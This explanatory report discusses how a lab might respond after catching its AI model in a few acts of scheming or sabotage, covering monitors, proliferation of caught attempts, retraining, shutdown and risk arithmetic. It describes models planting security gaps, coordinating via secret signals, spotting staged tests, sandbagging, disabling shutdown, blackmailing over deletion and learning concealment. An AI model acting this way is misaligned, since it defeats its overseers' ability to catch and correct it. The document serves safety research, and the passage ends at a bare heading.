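# Responding to a few caught instances of AI scheming or sabotage

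## What it means to catch a model, and the choices that follow

In AI safety research, scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not share while appearing to cooperate. Sabotage means that a model deliberately damages or degrades the work or safeguards people have trusted it with. Much research concerns how a developer might detect either one. A developer that has caught a handful of examples must then decide whether to keep using the model under closer watch, retrain it, or withdraw it.

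Suppose a laboratory uses a language model to write and maintain its internal software. An engineer reviewing one of the model's changes to the system that controls access to the laboratory's stored models finds that, in one unusual circumstance, the new code allows a request it should refuse. This alone would look like an ordinary bug, but the model also wrote the tests, and they cover every circumstance except this one. Its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) also includes a remark that the gap would be useful later. The engineers then review the past month's changes and find two more like it.

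The model in this story does the work and takes the actions, and researchers call it the policy. The laboratory most likely also runs a monitor, which reads the policy's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious ones for a person to check. A monitor can be a weaker model, a second copy of the policy, or a simple classifier attached to the policy's internal activity. In the invented case, the monitor flagged none of the three changes.

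The behavior of a policy or a monitor comes from billions of numerical parameters, not from rules that someone wrote out. The developer sets these parameters by training. It runs the model on many examples and scores the outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make well-scored outputs more likely and badly scored ones less likely. One example rarely changes a model much. Training changes the model's tendency to produce certain outputs in certain situations, and the developer has no way to delete a purpose directly. All the copies running in the laboratory share the same parameters, so the three planted flaws are evidence about one model even if three separate copies wrote them.

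### The standard of proof

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use possibly scheming models safely. Its January 2024 publication *Catching AIs red-handed* defines a model as caught when its developer can point to inputs on which the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than one would expect if it were not purposefully looking for chances to take them.

This is a claim about probabilities, and a single output seldom establishes it. The engineers in the story would want to give the model the same task again, perhaps a hundred times, and count how often the gap appears together with the missing test. They would also need to know roughly how often an equally skilled honest model would make both errors together. The definition covers only the model that the developer has deployed or plans to deploy. Catching a similar model, trained in a similar way, could still justify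 a shutdown or persuade outsiders, but it would do little to help the developer keep using this one more safely.

In Redwood Research's example, one copy of a model, working as a programmer inside the laboratory, slips a vulnerability into security-critical software. A second copy, reviewing the code, avoids writing the test that would expose the vulnerability, and a third tries to use it to take control of a machine in the datacenter. The example is clear because no innocent explanation fits all three acts. The definition is useful only if the developer has arranged its safeguards so that a model cannot do catastrophic harm without at some point taking a step that is clearly deliberate. Redwood thinks a developer can probably arrange this, at least for harms that take only a few actions.

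Much worrying evidence does not amount to catching a model. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and study the result, but that shows little about the deployed model. They can also search for strange inputs, such as strings of random characters, that make a model do something terrible, but they may be unable to tell whether they found a hidden disposition or tricked the model. Reports from the public also fall short, because even an alarming screenshot records only one output, with no reruns and no comparison. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, but their category includes behavior that is either covert or misaligned but not both.

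Redwood wants extreme confidence before anyone declares that a model has been caught. It expects that this would take a very large investigation, built up from smaller ones, possibly with the model out of use in the meantime. A promise to shut down after a catch is practical for a developer only if false alarms are rare. Researchers can also use the caught behavior in experiments, but the results will mislead them if the behavior was really an accident.

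Evidence of misalignment also has to persuade people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a tool that reads a model's internal activity and reports that some action would have very bad consequences and was unlikely to be accidental, when no human can understand why, even after an explanation. The post predicts that such a report would not convince the relevant managers and officials to take costly action, however well supported the method. Internal evidence would still help in finding an input on which the model does something plainly bad, though a searcher who pushes hard enough might make any model look guilty. The post doesn't test its prediction, but the prediction does suggest that the engineers in the story should present the code and the missing tests first.

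### One plain act, or many doubtful ones

The planted flaw is a single act that investigators can examine and perhaps reach a conclusion about. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* calls such acts attacks and contrasts them with a pattern spread over many actions. A model might repeatedly skew research results slightly, or make small coding choices that each leave the software slightly easier to break into. None of these actions would prove sabotage on its own, but together they might be strong evidence of it.

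A pattern of this kind leaves the developer with much less to work with. Suppose that perhaps sixty of four hundred code changes are weaker than they should be, and nobody can tell which of the sixty were deliberate. Training the model against all sixty would mostly punish honest mistakes, and a monitor trained on them would learn to recognize mediocre code. Rerunning the model on any of those tasks would produce more mediocre code, which wouldn't show whether the original weakness was deliberate. The developer can infer sabotage only by comparing the model's error rate with that of an honest model of equal ability, which it may not have.

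The developer can look at how the pattern varies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating why models misbehave, suggests checking whether the frequency of murky behavior varies with task difficulty, the degree of oversight, or what the model stands to gain. If the weak code is concentrated in places that no one reviews, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. Redwood finds these slow failures more confusing to reason about than attacks and often leaves them out for simplicity, so its more hopeful conclusions about how useful a few examples can be apply mainly to attacks.

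### The same act, different motives

Redwood Research concedes that even proof that an act was deliberate does not prove scheming. The planted flaw has at least three possible explanations. The model may have made an error by copying an outdated pattern and overlooking a case. It may have been reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If training rewarded changes that pass their tests, the model could pass by leaving out an awkward test. Or the model may be scheming and have left the gap for later use.

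The remedy depends on whether the model made an error, was reward hacking, or was scheming. Clearer instructions, or a simple filter that holds risky actions until a person approves them, may be enough for an error. Reward hacking calls for fixing the scoring that rewarded it. A scheming model would look for a way around the filter, so the developer would need sturdier and more expensive restrictions. This report uses "motive" as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* does, to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations, and makes no claim about a model's inner life.

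It is reasonable to start out skeptical, because the same post collects ten alarming cases for which investigators later found benign explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. In another, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when threatened with deletion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs, and in 18% after the researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals.

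Investigators can sometimes learn more by changing the situation and predicting the result. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software library. The check found many older errors that blocked the model's own work, and in 13% of runs the model worked around them, against its instructions, instead of fixing them. If the model was avoiding effort, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and they did. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to pick the narrow review after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the model really was avoiding effort and that they had no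 substantial evidence that it knowingly disobeyed. They acknowledged that it might have recognized the test or found it confusing.

A familiar label such as "reward hacking" does not establish a model's motive either. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper built on six such investigations, found that reward hacking was strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones. The chain of thought is the best source of hypotheses about motive, but it is weak proof. Anthropic at first described its models' intrusions into outside systems as closer to operational failures. In September 2026 it described them as misalignment, having decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

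Sometimes the only evidence of scheming is the model's reasoning text. *Misalignment classifiers*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute's control team, describes an agent that passes unchecked input to a database function after remarking in its notes that this is a great opportunity to escape. Without the remark, its actions would look exactly like a careless programmer's. In the invented case, the engineers have stronger evidence because they also have the missing tests, though a skeptic could still attribute those to reward hacking.

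Uncertainty about motive is less of an obstacle than it might seem for a developer that keeps using the model. Redwood Research points out that the other reasons a model might deliberately do serious harm are also quite alarming, and that catching more examples never leaves such a developer worse off. The motive matters most when the developer chooses a permanent remedy.

### Why a handful of examples is a problem in itself

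Ordinary training works well on faults that are common and easy to label. If a chatbot's answers are too long, its developer can gather thousands of examples in a day, and almost anyone can label them. But caught instances of scheming or sabotage are rare, each one may need an investigation before anyone can label it, and a scheming model would try to hide what it was doing.

Searching harder for misbehavior helps only up to a point. The classifiers in *Misalignment classifiers* flag about one transcript in a thousand, so that people can read everything flagged. The other 99.9% is too much to read, and if real cases are rare, even a large random sample of it would contain few. The developer learns how many of the flagged transcripts were false alarms, but very little about how many cases it missed. Developers can get more examples by building artificial situations that provoke misbehavior,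 but this takes a lot of labor and may produce a given behavior only about 1% of the time.

Researchers can also write the missing examples themselves, but these would be off-policy. An on-policy example is one the model itself produced, in the context that the record shows. An off-policy example is one that a person or another model wrote, or that somebody altered afterwards. If a researcher instructs a model to plant a flaw and then deletes the instruction from the transcript, the result is off-policy, because no model planted that flaw unprompted. Off-policy examples are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may look quite unlike what the real model would do. Before the first catch, a developer has only off-policy examples to train a monitor on. The three planted flaws are valuable largely because they are on-policy.

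Three examples are very few for training the policy itself. The usual worry about a scheming model is that it behaves as well as an honest one wherever anyone is checking, so training never penalizes its goals. A huge number of penalized attempts would mostly remove that worry. Redwood Research describes a handful as an awkward middle ground, because the examples do train against the behavior, but their effect is small compared with everything else that shaped the model. Experiments are needed to find out how much difference they make. Redwood guesses that retraining the policy might take hundreds or thousands of examples, while a simple monitor may improve noticeably after a single on-policy one.

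### Four responses

A developer in this position can do four things, separately or together.

- It can proliferate the attempts, turning each one into many varied examples by changing the situation slightly and running the model again.
- It can train monitors on the attempts, so that they are more likely to flag the next one.
- It can retrain the policy, penalizing the caught behavior or rewarding the model for reporting it.
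- It can shut the model down, which Redwood Research takes to mean restricting it to a small group of people who know they cannot trust it.

Proliferation is mostly a means to the other ends, since it supplies examples that both monitors and retraining need. Researchers can keep studying a model that has been shut down in Redwood's sense. Training a separate monitor doesn't change the policy, so the old examples remain useful. Retraining the policy changes the model that produced them, which makes the three planted flaws off-policy, and the new model might not plant them in those exact places even if it attempts sabotage just as often. A developer that plans to do both therefore has a reason to get what it can from the original model before retraining it.

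## The case for using caught attempts to keep a model in service

A developer that catches its model attempting sabotage would usually be safest if it stopped using the model, but it might not stop. Redwood Research thinks a responsible developer could accept the risk if the model's work would greatly reduce the danger from other AI systems, including those of less careful companies. A developer might also keep using the model without good justification, because customers depend on it or competitors are close behind.

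In *Catching AIs red-handed* (2024), Redwood Research proposed that even a few examples of a model's caught attempts can be used to make its later attempts much less likely to succeed. It named this problem few-shot catastrophe prevention. Redwood revised the proposal in *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* (2025) and added rough estimates of how well it might work. It describes the approach as something for truly desperate circumstances, and would want independent experts to approve the decision first.

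### Turning one attempt into many

Proliferation starts from the record of a single caught attempt. Suppose the laboratory in the invented case catches a more elaborate attempt, structured like one of Redwood's examples. One copy of the model, the writer, plants a gap in the access-control code. Another copy, the reviewer, notices the gap and passes its location along instead of reporting it. A third copy, the operator, tries to use the gap. A weaker model that the laboratory trusts flags the operator's request, and a person reads the request and stops it.

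The laboratory has saved the text that each copy received. A language model carries no memory from one run to the next, so engineers can send the reviewer the same text again and it will have no way of telling that this is a rerun. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, compared this to editing an earlier message in a chatbot conversation when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. The engineers can then do four things:

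1. They can let the operator continue. Inside a sealed simulation, they return whatever the system would have returned if the request had worked, and record what the copy does next.
2. They can change the reviewer's situation so that its old route is closed. The gap is still there, but the reviewer can no longer reach the operator. If it finds another way to exploit the gap, the engineers have a new attempt, perhaps involving a different copy.
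3. They can vary the details of the reviewer's input one at a time, to learn which of them it needs to see before it will do something harmful.
4. They can search the records for other copies that saw the gap, check what those copies did, and rerun them with altered inputs too.

The simulation might reveal the most. Shlegeris expects that a model halfway through an escape would be under pressure to use everything it had held back, such as software vulnerabilities it had noticed but never reported. The engineers would see the model exploit those vulnerabilities without suffering any damage.

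To avoid supplying this material, a scheming model would do best to recognize staged variants and behave innocently, perhaps even reporting the gap. Redwood thinks this would be hard to do consistently, because the model's copies also have to cooperate when an attempt is real. Real opportunities differ in their details, so if the reviewer helps only when every detail matches its expectations, it will pass up most of them. If it tolerates small differences, it will also go along with variants that the engineers have changed slightly. If it reports the gap whenever it is in doubt, it will expose real attempts too. Redwood concludes only that proliferation will probably work to some extent, and nobody has tried it on a real scheming model.

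Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shlegeris, reasonably objected that if engineers can fool the model with a simulation, they should be able to write the opening steps of an escape themselves, without waiting to catch one. Shlegeris answered that the model must have some way to convince itself that an attempt is real, and that copies of it could easily settle on a sign that would almost never appear by chance. That sign would be in the record of a real attempt but missing from an invented opening. He also conceded that models are very good at recognizing their own style, which is a reason to keep the model's own words in a variant wherever possible.

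If copies do use such a sign, catching it could give engineers the most useful evidence in the record. They could change the suspected sign and see whether the other copies still cooperate. Redwood finds it plausible that a single example would remove almost all the risk from attacks, because engineers could make many similar examples and use them to train a version of the model to report future attempts.

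All of this works better on long attempts than on short ones, because engineers have much less to vary when a lone copy does its damage in one step. Redwood expects a serious escape to take more than five actions, spread across copies with different information, and wants developers to design their security so that no shorter escape can succeed.

### Putting the examples to work

The most obvious use for the examples is to train monitors, which could learn only from off-policy attacks before the first catch. Proliferation supplies many on-policy ones. It can also supply closely matched pairs, because some variants will lead the model to do harm while nearly identical ones don't. Redwood suggests comparing the model's internal activity across such pairs. Most of the differences should then relate to the attack rather than to the programming language or the task.

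Redwood expects caught attempts to improve some kinds of monitor more than others. It is most hopeful about probes, simple classifiers that read the policy's internal activity. It is less hopeful about training a weaker trusted model, which might not be able to recognize a sophisticated attack however many examples it has seen. A copy of the policy would be able to, but the developer would then be training a possible schemer to report on its own behavior, and Redwood finds the result hard to predict.

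Redwood Research's *Prefix cache untrusted monitors* describes a compromise between a probe and a full copy. After the policy acts, a separately trained copy is asked a short question, such as whether the last action was bad. The copy reuses the internal state that the policy computed while working, so it doesn't have to reread the whole record. This could cut the compute needed for monitoring by perhaps half, and it ensures that the monitor understands the situation exactly as the policy did. Before the first catch, the design would be close to useless against a schemer, since it amounts to asking the model whether it has misbehaved. Training on a varied set of caught attempts might make it a good monitor. Redwood warns that the reused state could also carry over the policy's misaligned reasoning, which might lead the monitor to keep lying.

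A developer can also run an improved monitor on past actions. Some attempts may have failed without anyone noticing, perhaps because a later copy of the model didn't see what an earlier one had started, or because a safeguard replaced a suspicious action without sending it to a person. The monitor might find these cases, and each would be another example to train on. Rechecking everything would be expensive, but Redwood suggests ways to reduce the cost. The developer can recheck only the most suspicious tenth of past actions. It can store a small sample of the model's internal activity, which would take about 25 times as much space as the text alone, so that new probes can run on old work. It can also recheck less often as catches accumulate, for instance after the first, second, fourth and eighth, so that a thousand catches would require only about ten searches.

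A caught attempt also tests the developer's other safeguards. Engineers can see which ones detected the attempt, which ones missed it, and how many more would have had to fail for the model to succeed. If the attempt reveals that the model knew of a software weakness, they can repair it or leave it as a tripwire that raises an alarm when anyone tries to exploit it. An attempt may also reveal knowledge that the model concealed in tests. For example, developers would find it very hard to test whether a model knows of even one undiscovered flaw in a widely used operating system if the model hides that knowledge.

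The developer can also confront the model by showing it the record and asking for an explanation. The explanation may be false, but engineers can compare it with how the model behaves when they vary the situation. Redwood suggests that a genuine record might also convince the model that its developer knows what it did, because such a record would be hard to fake. A model with nothing left to hide might be more willing to make a deal, such as honest work in return for some later payment. The skeptic in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a published dialogue with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, doubts that such deals would hold, because people can't yet make a contract with a model that binds their own future actions. Redwood also notes that a model that learns it has been caught might attack more often and put less effort into its ordinary work. Engineers can limit this risk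 by confronting a single copy and keeping the conversation out of the text and training data that other copies receive.

Redwood also suggests staging an escape to get full effort from a model that deliberately does poor work. The model might try its hardest if it believed it was working toward its own escape, and the developer could record that effort and train the model to work that hard all the time. Redwood worries that this could turn an inconsistent schemer into a consistent one, and would use the method only for tasks whose results people can check. Shlegeris advises against getting much work out of a model this way.

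The caught attempts keep some of their value even if the developer shuts the model down. After training a successor using a method meant to prevent scheming, the developer can show it the old attempts and see whether it joins in. This test is informative only if the successor's training data didn't include records of those attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Whether continued use is tolerable depends on how much each catch reduces the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Redwood illustrates this with a developer whose safeguards catch 99% of attempts, while the remaining 1% succeed. If the model makes 100 attempts and the developer learns nothing from any of them, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Redwood calls this unacceptable, so even a good safeguard is not enough if it never improves.

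If every catch halves the model's chance of success on the next attempt, the chances run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and add up to about 2% however long the model keeps trying. Half of that risk comes from the first attempt, before the developer has learned anything.

Halving is a generous assumption. If each catch cuts the chance of success by only 10%, successive attempts have chances of 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and over 100 attempts the model has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding. If each catch cuts it by 1%, the figure is 47%, which is not much better than if the developer learned nothing. In general, if the first attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each catch multiplies the chance by a fixed factor *r*, the total can't exceed *p*/(1 − *r*). That limit is twice the initial risk when *r* is 0.5 and ten times the initial risk when *r* is 0.9, so the total depends much more on how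 fast the developer learns than on how many times the model tries.

This calculation also assumes that the developer catches every failed attempt. As Redwood points out in the same post, some attempts fail unnoticed, and the developer learns nothing from them unless a later search finds them. If half of the failures go unnoticed and each catch still halves the model's chance of success, the total risk rises from about 2% to about 4%.

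The developer would also like to know how many attempts to expect. Redwood considers a model that makes more than 1,000 attempts over its deployment and can't tell whether it is early or late in the deployment. If people carefully oversee the first 0.25% of the deployment, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt falls in that period, although the overseers might still miss it. With 100 attempts, that chance drops to 22%. A model that attacks rarely has fewer chances to succeed, but it also gives the developer fewer examples and less warning.

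### When a catch lowers the estimated risk

Redwood makes the more surprising claim that a developer might reasonably think its model less dangerous after catching it in an escape attempt, a point Shlegeris made to 80,000 Hours. If the developer already thought there was a 30% chance that the model was misaligned, becoming certain of it only raises that probability about threefold. The failed attempt might reveal enough about the model's methods to outweigh that increase.

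Redwood gives an example with invented numbers. A developer initially thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is scheming. A team playing the part of a hostile model tested the developer's safeguards and escaped in only 0.5% of trials. The developer doesn't fully trust these tests, so it estimates that a scheming model would have a 5% chance of escaping before it was first caught and a 10% chance of escaping at any point. It therefore estimates the overall risk at 25% of 10%, or 2.5%.

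The developer then catches an attempt. Several safeguards each blocked it independently, and nothing about it suggests that the testing team overlooked an important strategy. The developer now trusts its tests more, so it lowers its estimate of the chance of an escape before the next catch to 2%. After it multiplies the attempt and improves its safeguards, it lowers this estimate to 1%, and puts the chance of an escape at any later point at 2%. Although the developer is now certain that the model is scheming, its overall estimate of the risk has fallen from 2.5% to 2% (100% of 2%).

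Certainty that the model is scheming multiplies the overall risk by four, and the drop from 10% to 2% divides it by five, so the risk falls by a fifth. Small changes to the assumptions would reverse this result. In the table, belief in scheming stays at 100% after the catch.

| Case | Belief in scheming before | Escape chance if scheming, before and after | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
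|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's numbers | 25% | 10%, then 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Less improvement | 25% | 10%, then 4% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Less initial suspicion | 10% | 10%, then 2% | 1% | 2% |
| More initial suspicion | 50% | 10%, then 2% | 5% | 2% |

Catching a model scheming is more likely to reassure a developer that already suspected it, because the attempt is less of a surprise. A developer that thought scheming unlikely should usually be more worried afterward, even if its safeguards worked well.

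The drop from 10% to 2% is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the original 10% was the risk of an escape before the first catch, and that danger has passed when the developer makes its new estimate. The remaining risk was a little over 5%, which already allowed for the improvements the developer expected to make after a catch. If the investigation had gone about as well as expected, the overall estimate would have more than doubled, from 2.5% to over 5%. It fell to 2% because the investigation went unusually well. On these numbers, a developer should expect a catch to raise its estimate on average, though some catches will lower it.

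Redwood acknowledges that the story is optimistic. The developer catches the model twice more, keeps improving its safeguards, eventually retrains the policy, and retires the model once there is a trusted successor. Redwood adds that an investigation could equally show that the attempt came far too close to success, in which case the developer should shut the model down.

### The estimates of 2025

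The 2025 post replaces the single rate of learning with a series of probabilities. Each is the chance that the developer catches an attack before one succeeds, given how many examples it already has. Multiplying the probabilities for no examples, one example, two examples and so on gives the developer's overall chance of staying safe. The formula allows some catches to help more than others, so the developer can consider how much the first example helps compared with the fiftieth. Like much of Redwood's reasoning, it covers only attacks.

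Redwood's plan follows the same order. After the first catch, the developer uses the model more cautiously and accepts getting less work from it. After every catch, the developer uses the attempt to improve its defenses. Once it has many examples, it trains the model not to make such attempts.

Redwood's informed guess is that continued use would add between one and five times the risk the developer ran before the first catch. If every catch cuts the model's chance of succeeding by the same proportion, an added risk equal to the original means that each catch halves the chance, and an added risk of five times the original means that each cuts it by about 17%. With cuts of 10%, the added risk would be about nine times the original, well outside Redwood's range. The estimate is therefore a fairly strong claim about how much developers would learn from each catch, and no one has measured this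 on a model that schemes without having been trained to.

The estimate also doesn't show whether the original risk was acceptable. If a model had a 0.1% chance of escaping before the first catch, a developer with a good reason to continue might tolerate five times that risk, but five times a 5% chance would be alarming.

Redwood also guesses that between 10 and 1,000 catches would probably provide enough data to mostly resolve the risk of escape, by training the policy or by some more elaborate method. If safeguards let 1% of attempts through and never improve, a developer has about a 10% chance that at least one of 10 attempts succeeds, and at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. The upper end of the range is therefore practical only if the monitors improve a great deal along the way, or if proliferation can generate the remaining examples from a few dozen real catches.

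Some evidence suggests that training on a few examples can be enough in an easier setting. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports an experiment in which training on ten verified answers restored 83 to 99% of the performance that researchers had taught a model to hide. But that model hid its ability most of the time when instructed to, and on questions with known answers. Training would have far less bad behavior to correct in a model that attempts sabotage once in a million actions.

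Redwood thinks most research should still focus on catching the first attempt, since the situation afterward is likely to be similar but easier, in ways that are hard to predict. This fits the arithmetic, in which the first attempt is the most dangerous.

### Decoys, close copies and new kinds of attempt

A scheming model might make clumsy attempts on purpose, so that its developer feels safe or spends effort on the wrong defenses. Redwood takes this possibility seriously and says it would be hard to be confident that a caught attempt was real. But it argues that a model can't do serious harm with decoys alone. The model has to make a serious attempt at some point, and the developer should never stop testing whether its safeguards would catch one. If the developer does this, Redwood thinks decoys would be a poor strategy, because the model would reveal its intentions and gain little.

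This is a good reply about the safeguards, but it gives less support to the reassuring example. In that example, the developer lowered its estimate partly because the attempt had come nowhere near success, which is also how a decoy would look. A developer that can't rule out decoys can still train its monitors on the attempt and fix any weaknesses the attempt exposed, but it should be slow to conclude that the model is less capable than it had feared.

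Proliferation has a similar weakness. Five hundred variants of one planted gap may all share the same programming language, type of flaw and kind of note between copies. A monitor could score well on them by learning any of these features, and then miss an attempt to corrupt a future model's training data. Redwood advises directing extra effort at the methods the model has used, while keeping the general defenses strong enough to pass the original tests. This prevents the developer from becoming less safe as it specializes, but the variants are still less informative than five hundred different examples would be.

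How far a monitor can generalize may depend on what happens inside the model. When Wiblin asked whether one example would help against quite different routes of escape, Shlegeris said it was unclear. If the model internally represents its intention to escape, a probe could learn to detect that representation, and it might work whatever route the model took. If each kind of attack involves different internal activity, the developer might have to catch each kind separately. In *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), retraining a monitor on one caught behavior reduced its cover-ups of four other behaviors from 91% to between 14 and 20% under three of four training methods. This early result is encouraging, though the researchers had planted all five behaviors themselves.

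The skeptic in the dialogue with Greenblatt has a broader doubt: he thinks developers may well find clear cases of scheming, but he doesn't see how that would lead to a model that does more useful work. Greenblatt replies that the effect of catching a model lies somewhere between changing nothing and solving the problem. If it changed nothing, the model could attack constantly without making its position any worse, which is unrealistic because the developer could at least train on the attacks. He thinks it is too optimistic to assume that one catch would solve the problem. He concedes that how much a catch helps depends on hard questions about how much can be learned from a few examples.

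Greenblatt also thinks a few examples can help a developer block the next attempt, for instance with probes, but he is considerably more doubtful that a single example would help much in finding a credible way to stop models from scheming. A developer that follows Redwood's plan may therefore be left with a model that is still inclined to escape but increasingly unable to, and its safety then depends on the monitors continuing to work.

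The approach depends most of all on people understanding what the model did. Someone has to confirm that the attempt was deliberate, label the variants, and recognize the weakness that needs repair. Redwood accepts that most of its techniques would fail for models vastly more capable than people. The approach may run into trouble well before that point. Redwood observes that when a monitor flags subtle research sabotage and no one can work out what is wrong with the research, the developer can't distinguish the flag from a false alarm. The developer then couldn't use a correct warning as a reason to act or as a training example.

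Some existing cases give a developer little to proliferate. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who studied GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model in September 2026. They found that it completed about 10% of the checklist on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where they first noticed the problem, the model's chain of thought showed no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. One of the researchers thought the model might have found the tasks questionable and been reluctant to refuse openly. OpenAI could measure the difference across many tasks, but proliferation requires a specific action that people can recognize as an attempt.

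## The argument that retraining selects for better concealment

Redwood Research proposes training monitors after every catch but not training the policy until the developer has many examples. Its post on monitors that reuse the policy's internal state treats training a monitor on caught attempts as fairly clearly a good idea, but is much less sure about training the policy. A monitor trained on an attempt should get better at recognizing attempts. Training the policy on one may make it less inclined to attempt sabotage or better at sabotage that nobody notices, and the developer sees fewer alarms in both cases.

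A model that has become honest and one that is honest only because it recognizes a test can behave identically in the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, argued that this makes scheming harder to train away than most other faults. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, and had worked with OpenAI on an attempt to train it away.

### The costs and benefits of training the policy

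Training on the planted flaws could teach the model what its developer can detect. In the invented case, penalizing the whole episode makes the gap, the missing test and the remark in the chain of thought all less likely. The remark may be the easiest for the model to drop, since it could plant the same flaw without writing it. Redwood Research adds that a model can sometimes reason, in a quite different setting, about examples it saw in training. The model might work out that its developer had caught it and switch to another method. Redwood would prefer that the model not know it had been caught, which is a reason to train a classifier and leave the model itself unchanged.

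Retraining may also make the model more cautious without making it less misaligned. The developer would then catch the model less often and have less evidence for improving its safeguards and convincing managers and officials that the danger is real.

Retraining also makes the remaining examples off-policy, and this can happen almost at once. Training uses the examples in small batches, and if the model attacks only under specific conditions, a single batch could change those conditions. Suppose the developer has 500 variants of one planted flaw and the first batch uses 20 of them. The model may then no longer plant the flaw in the other 480, which would make them nearly useless, because training has little effect on an action the model has already stopped taking. Redwood considers training on each attack as soon as it happens, but this wouldn't help with a large set of variants or with attacks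 that a search uncovers months later.

Frequent updates to the policy would also disrupt the work of people who rely on it, because each new version behaves slightly differently.

However, retraining might overcome some limits of monitors. Checking every output with a full copy of the policy may cost too much, so the developer would have to rely on probes and weaker models, which may miss sabotage attempts even after they are trained to catch them. If retraining on a few examples made the policy sufficiently aligned, it would not make such attempts. Redwood also thinks that having no model that is trying to cause harm is structurally safer than depending on a monitor that could fail at a critical moment.

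Retraining might even help with failures that people couldn't confirm even if a monitor flagged them, such as subtle research sabotage. Redwood's example is a model that tries to escape and also deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, on safety research. People can recognize the escape attempts, and training against them might also remove the sandbagging. A monitor that blocked the escapes would not affect the sandbagging.

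Redwood suggests getting part of this benefit indirectly. The developer could train the separate monitor to criticize the policy's work and suggest better actions, as well as to report attacks. If that monitor became honest, the developer could use its criticism to train the policy without training the policy on the escape attempts. Redwood still expects this to achieve less than successful retraining would.

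### A model with three types

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses the worry about concealment as a simple formula. It sorts all the models that a developer's training process might produce into three types. With probability *A* the model is aligned, meaning it behaves as intended and doesn't deceive. With probability *W* it is a schemer that the monitor detects at least some of the time. With probability *S* it is a schemer that evades the monitor. The three probabilities add up to 1.

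Suppose the developer penalizes everything the monitor catches, and this removes every detectable schemer and has no other effect. The other two types remain in their old proportions, so the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from *S* to *S*/(*A* + *S*). If *A* is 0.6, *W* is 0.3 and *S* is 0.1, it rises from 10% to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The probability of an aligned model also rises, from 60% to about 86%. The post concludes that, on these assumptions, anyone concerned mainly with existential catastrophe should almost never train against a scheming monitor.

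Training could do better than this if the lesson generalizes and models become aligned in situations the monitor never covered, or worse if it teaches concealment. The post measures this with a multiplier, *R*, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training divided by the same ratio before training. Training favors aligned models if *R* is above 1 and undetectable schemers if it is below 1.

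The break-even point follows in a few steps. After training, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers is *R* × *A*/*S*. Only those two types are left, so the new probability of an undetectable schemer is *S*/(*S* + *RA*). This is no higher than the original *S* when *S* + *RA* is at least 1. Since 1 is also *A* + *W* + *S*, the condition becomes

*R* ≥ (*A* + *W*)/*A*.

In the example, *R* must reach 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, to bring the probability of an undetectable schemer back down to 10%. The table shows the results of several possible effects of training, with the same starting numbers.

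| Effect of training | *R* | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Every detectable schemer becomes undetectable | 0.25 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Detectable schemers disappear, and neither other type gains on the other | 1 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Every detectable schemer becomes aligned | 1.5 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Every detectable schemer and half of the undetectable ones become aligned | 3.2 | 95% | 0% | 5% |

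Breaking even is hard because training must either align every model that would otherwise have been a detectable schemer, or align enough undetectable schemers to make up for those it creates.

The standard is arguably too strict, because it counts only undetectable schemers as a danger. Even with an *R* of 1, training cuts the total probability of scheming from 40% to 14%. In effect, it replaces each detectable schemer with a model that has a one-in-seven chance of being an undetectable one. If a detectable schemer is more than a seventh as dangerous as an undetectable one, training lowers the expected harm. A detectable schemer may well be less dangerous than that if the monitor catches it 99% of the time, before it does any damage, but it is surely more dangerous if the monitor catches it half the time.

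The post makes two exceptions. A developer about to hand over control to its models might want to remove as many schemers as it can, since even detectable ones would be catastrophic after the handover. A developer that trusts its other safeguards might accept a more deceptive model if it attacked less often.

A catch also changes the comparison, because the formula suits a developer choosing a training method before it knows which type of model it will get. The laboratory in the invented case already has its model, and if the planted flaws were scheming, that model is a detectable schemer. If the laboratory keeps the model, it knows roughly what type it has. If it retrains the model and *R* is 1, the result has about a 14% chance of being an undetectable schemer and an 86% chance of being aligned, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

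### Why more detections call for more caution

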